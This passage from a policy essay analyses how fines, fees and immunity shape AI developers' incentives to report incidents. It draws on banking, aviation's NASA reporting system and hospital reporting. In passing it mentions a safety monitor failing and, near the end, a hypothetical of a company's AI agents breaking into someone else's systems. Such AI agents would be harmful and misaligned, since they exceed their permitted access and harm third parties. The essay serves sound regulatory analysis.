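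The same arithmetic applies to AI incidents. Suppose a report costs a developer $10,000 to prepare, and an unreported critical incident has a 50% chance of being discovered. With a fine of $1 million, the developer should report any event with more than a 2% chance of being critical, because 2% × 50% × $1 million is $10,000. With a fine of $200,000, the cut-off rises to 10%.

Suppose the industry has 1,000 unusual events in a year. Ten have a 90% chance of being critical, 90 have a 20% chance and 900 have a 3% chance, so about 54 are critical. Officials can investigate 100 reports and can't tell from the text which events are critical.

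| Fine for a missed report | Events reported | Critical incidents among them | Critical incidents that officials find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100 | 27 | 27 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 54 | About 5 |

The larger fine doubles the number of critical incidents in the files and cuts the number that officials find by four fifths.

Experience in banking is consistent with the model. Takáts found that American banks filed more reports as fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The other reports may still have been useful, since investigators also search old reports when they open a new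 case.

AI developers have less reason than banks to flood the authorities with reports. American law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports, which are mostly about customers' conduct. A developer that reports an incident discloses its own failure and may invite an investigation. For serious incidents, concealment is therefore a greater danger than excessive reporting. Defensive reporting is more likely for minor events that nobody would find embarrassing, especially since California's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements does not mention failures to report incidents.

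Takáts suggested smaller fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $40,000 would raise the cut-off to 10% even with a fine of $1 million. But smaller fines would also make it cheaper to hide a serious incident, and a fee would penalize developers for reporting. It would be better to have developers estimate the probability that each event was critical. If the estimates were honest, officials who investigated the most probable cases first would find the same 27 incidents in their first 100 investigations. Ziosi and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the decisions that California has to make early.

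### Confidential reports and immunity

A regulator can also make honest disclosure less expensive, which lowers s in the formula, the amount a company saves by lying. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in fines and lawsuits. An expected fine of $50,000 for hiding the incident won't deter the developer. The same fine will deter it if the law protects prompt reporters enough that admitting the incident costs only $40,000.

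Since 1976, American aviation has given pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

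Pilots and others have filed about two million safety reports with NASA. The reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common those hazards are, because people choose what to report and NASA can't verify most of what they say.

A hospital can have a reporting system and still miss most incidents. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, compared hospitals' internal incident reports with harm that reviewers had found among Medicare patients. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events. The most common reason for not reporting an event was that staff hadn't realised they should. Immunity can't fix that, but a clearer definition of what to report might.

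A neutral body could take reports of AI near misses from engineers as well as from companies. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers who report certain risks, but an engineer who noticed a monitor failing for an hour may not want to become a whistleblower. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because there are only about a dozen large AI developers and a description of the model or the test could be enough to identify the company.

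Immunity would also have a downside for the public. Incident reports to the states are already confidential, and immunity could prevent the state from using an admission in court, which would remove one reason to avoid incidents. A narrower rule would waive the fine only for near misses that a company reports promptly and truthfully. A company whose agents broke into somebody else's systems would still have to tell the victim, and the victim could still sue.
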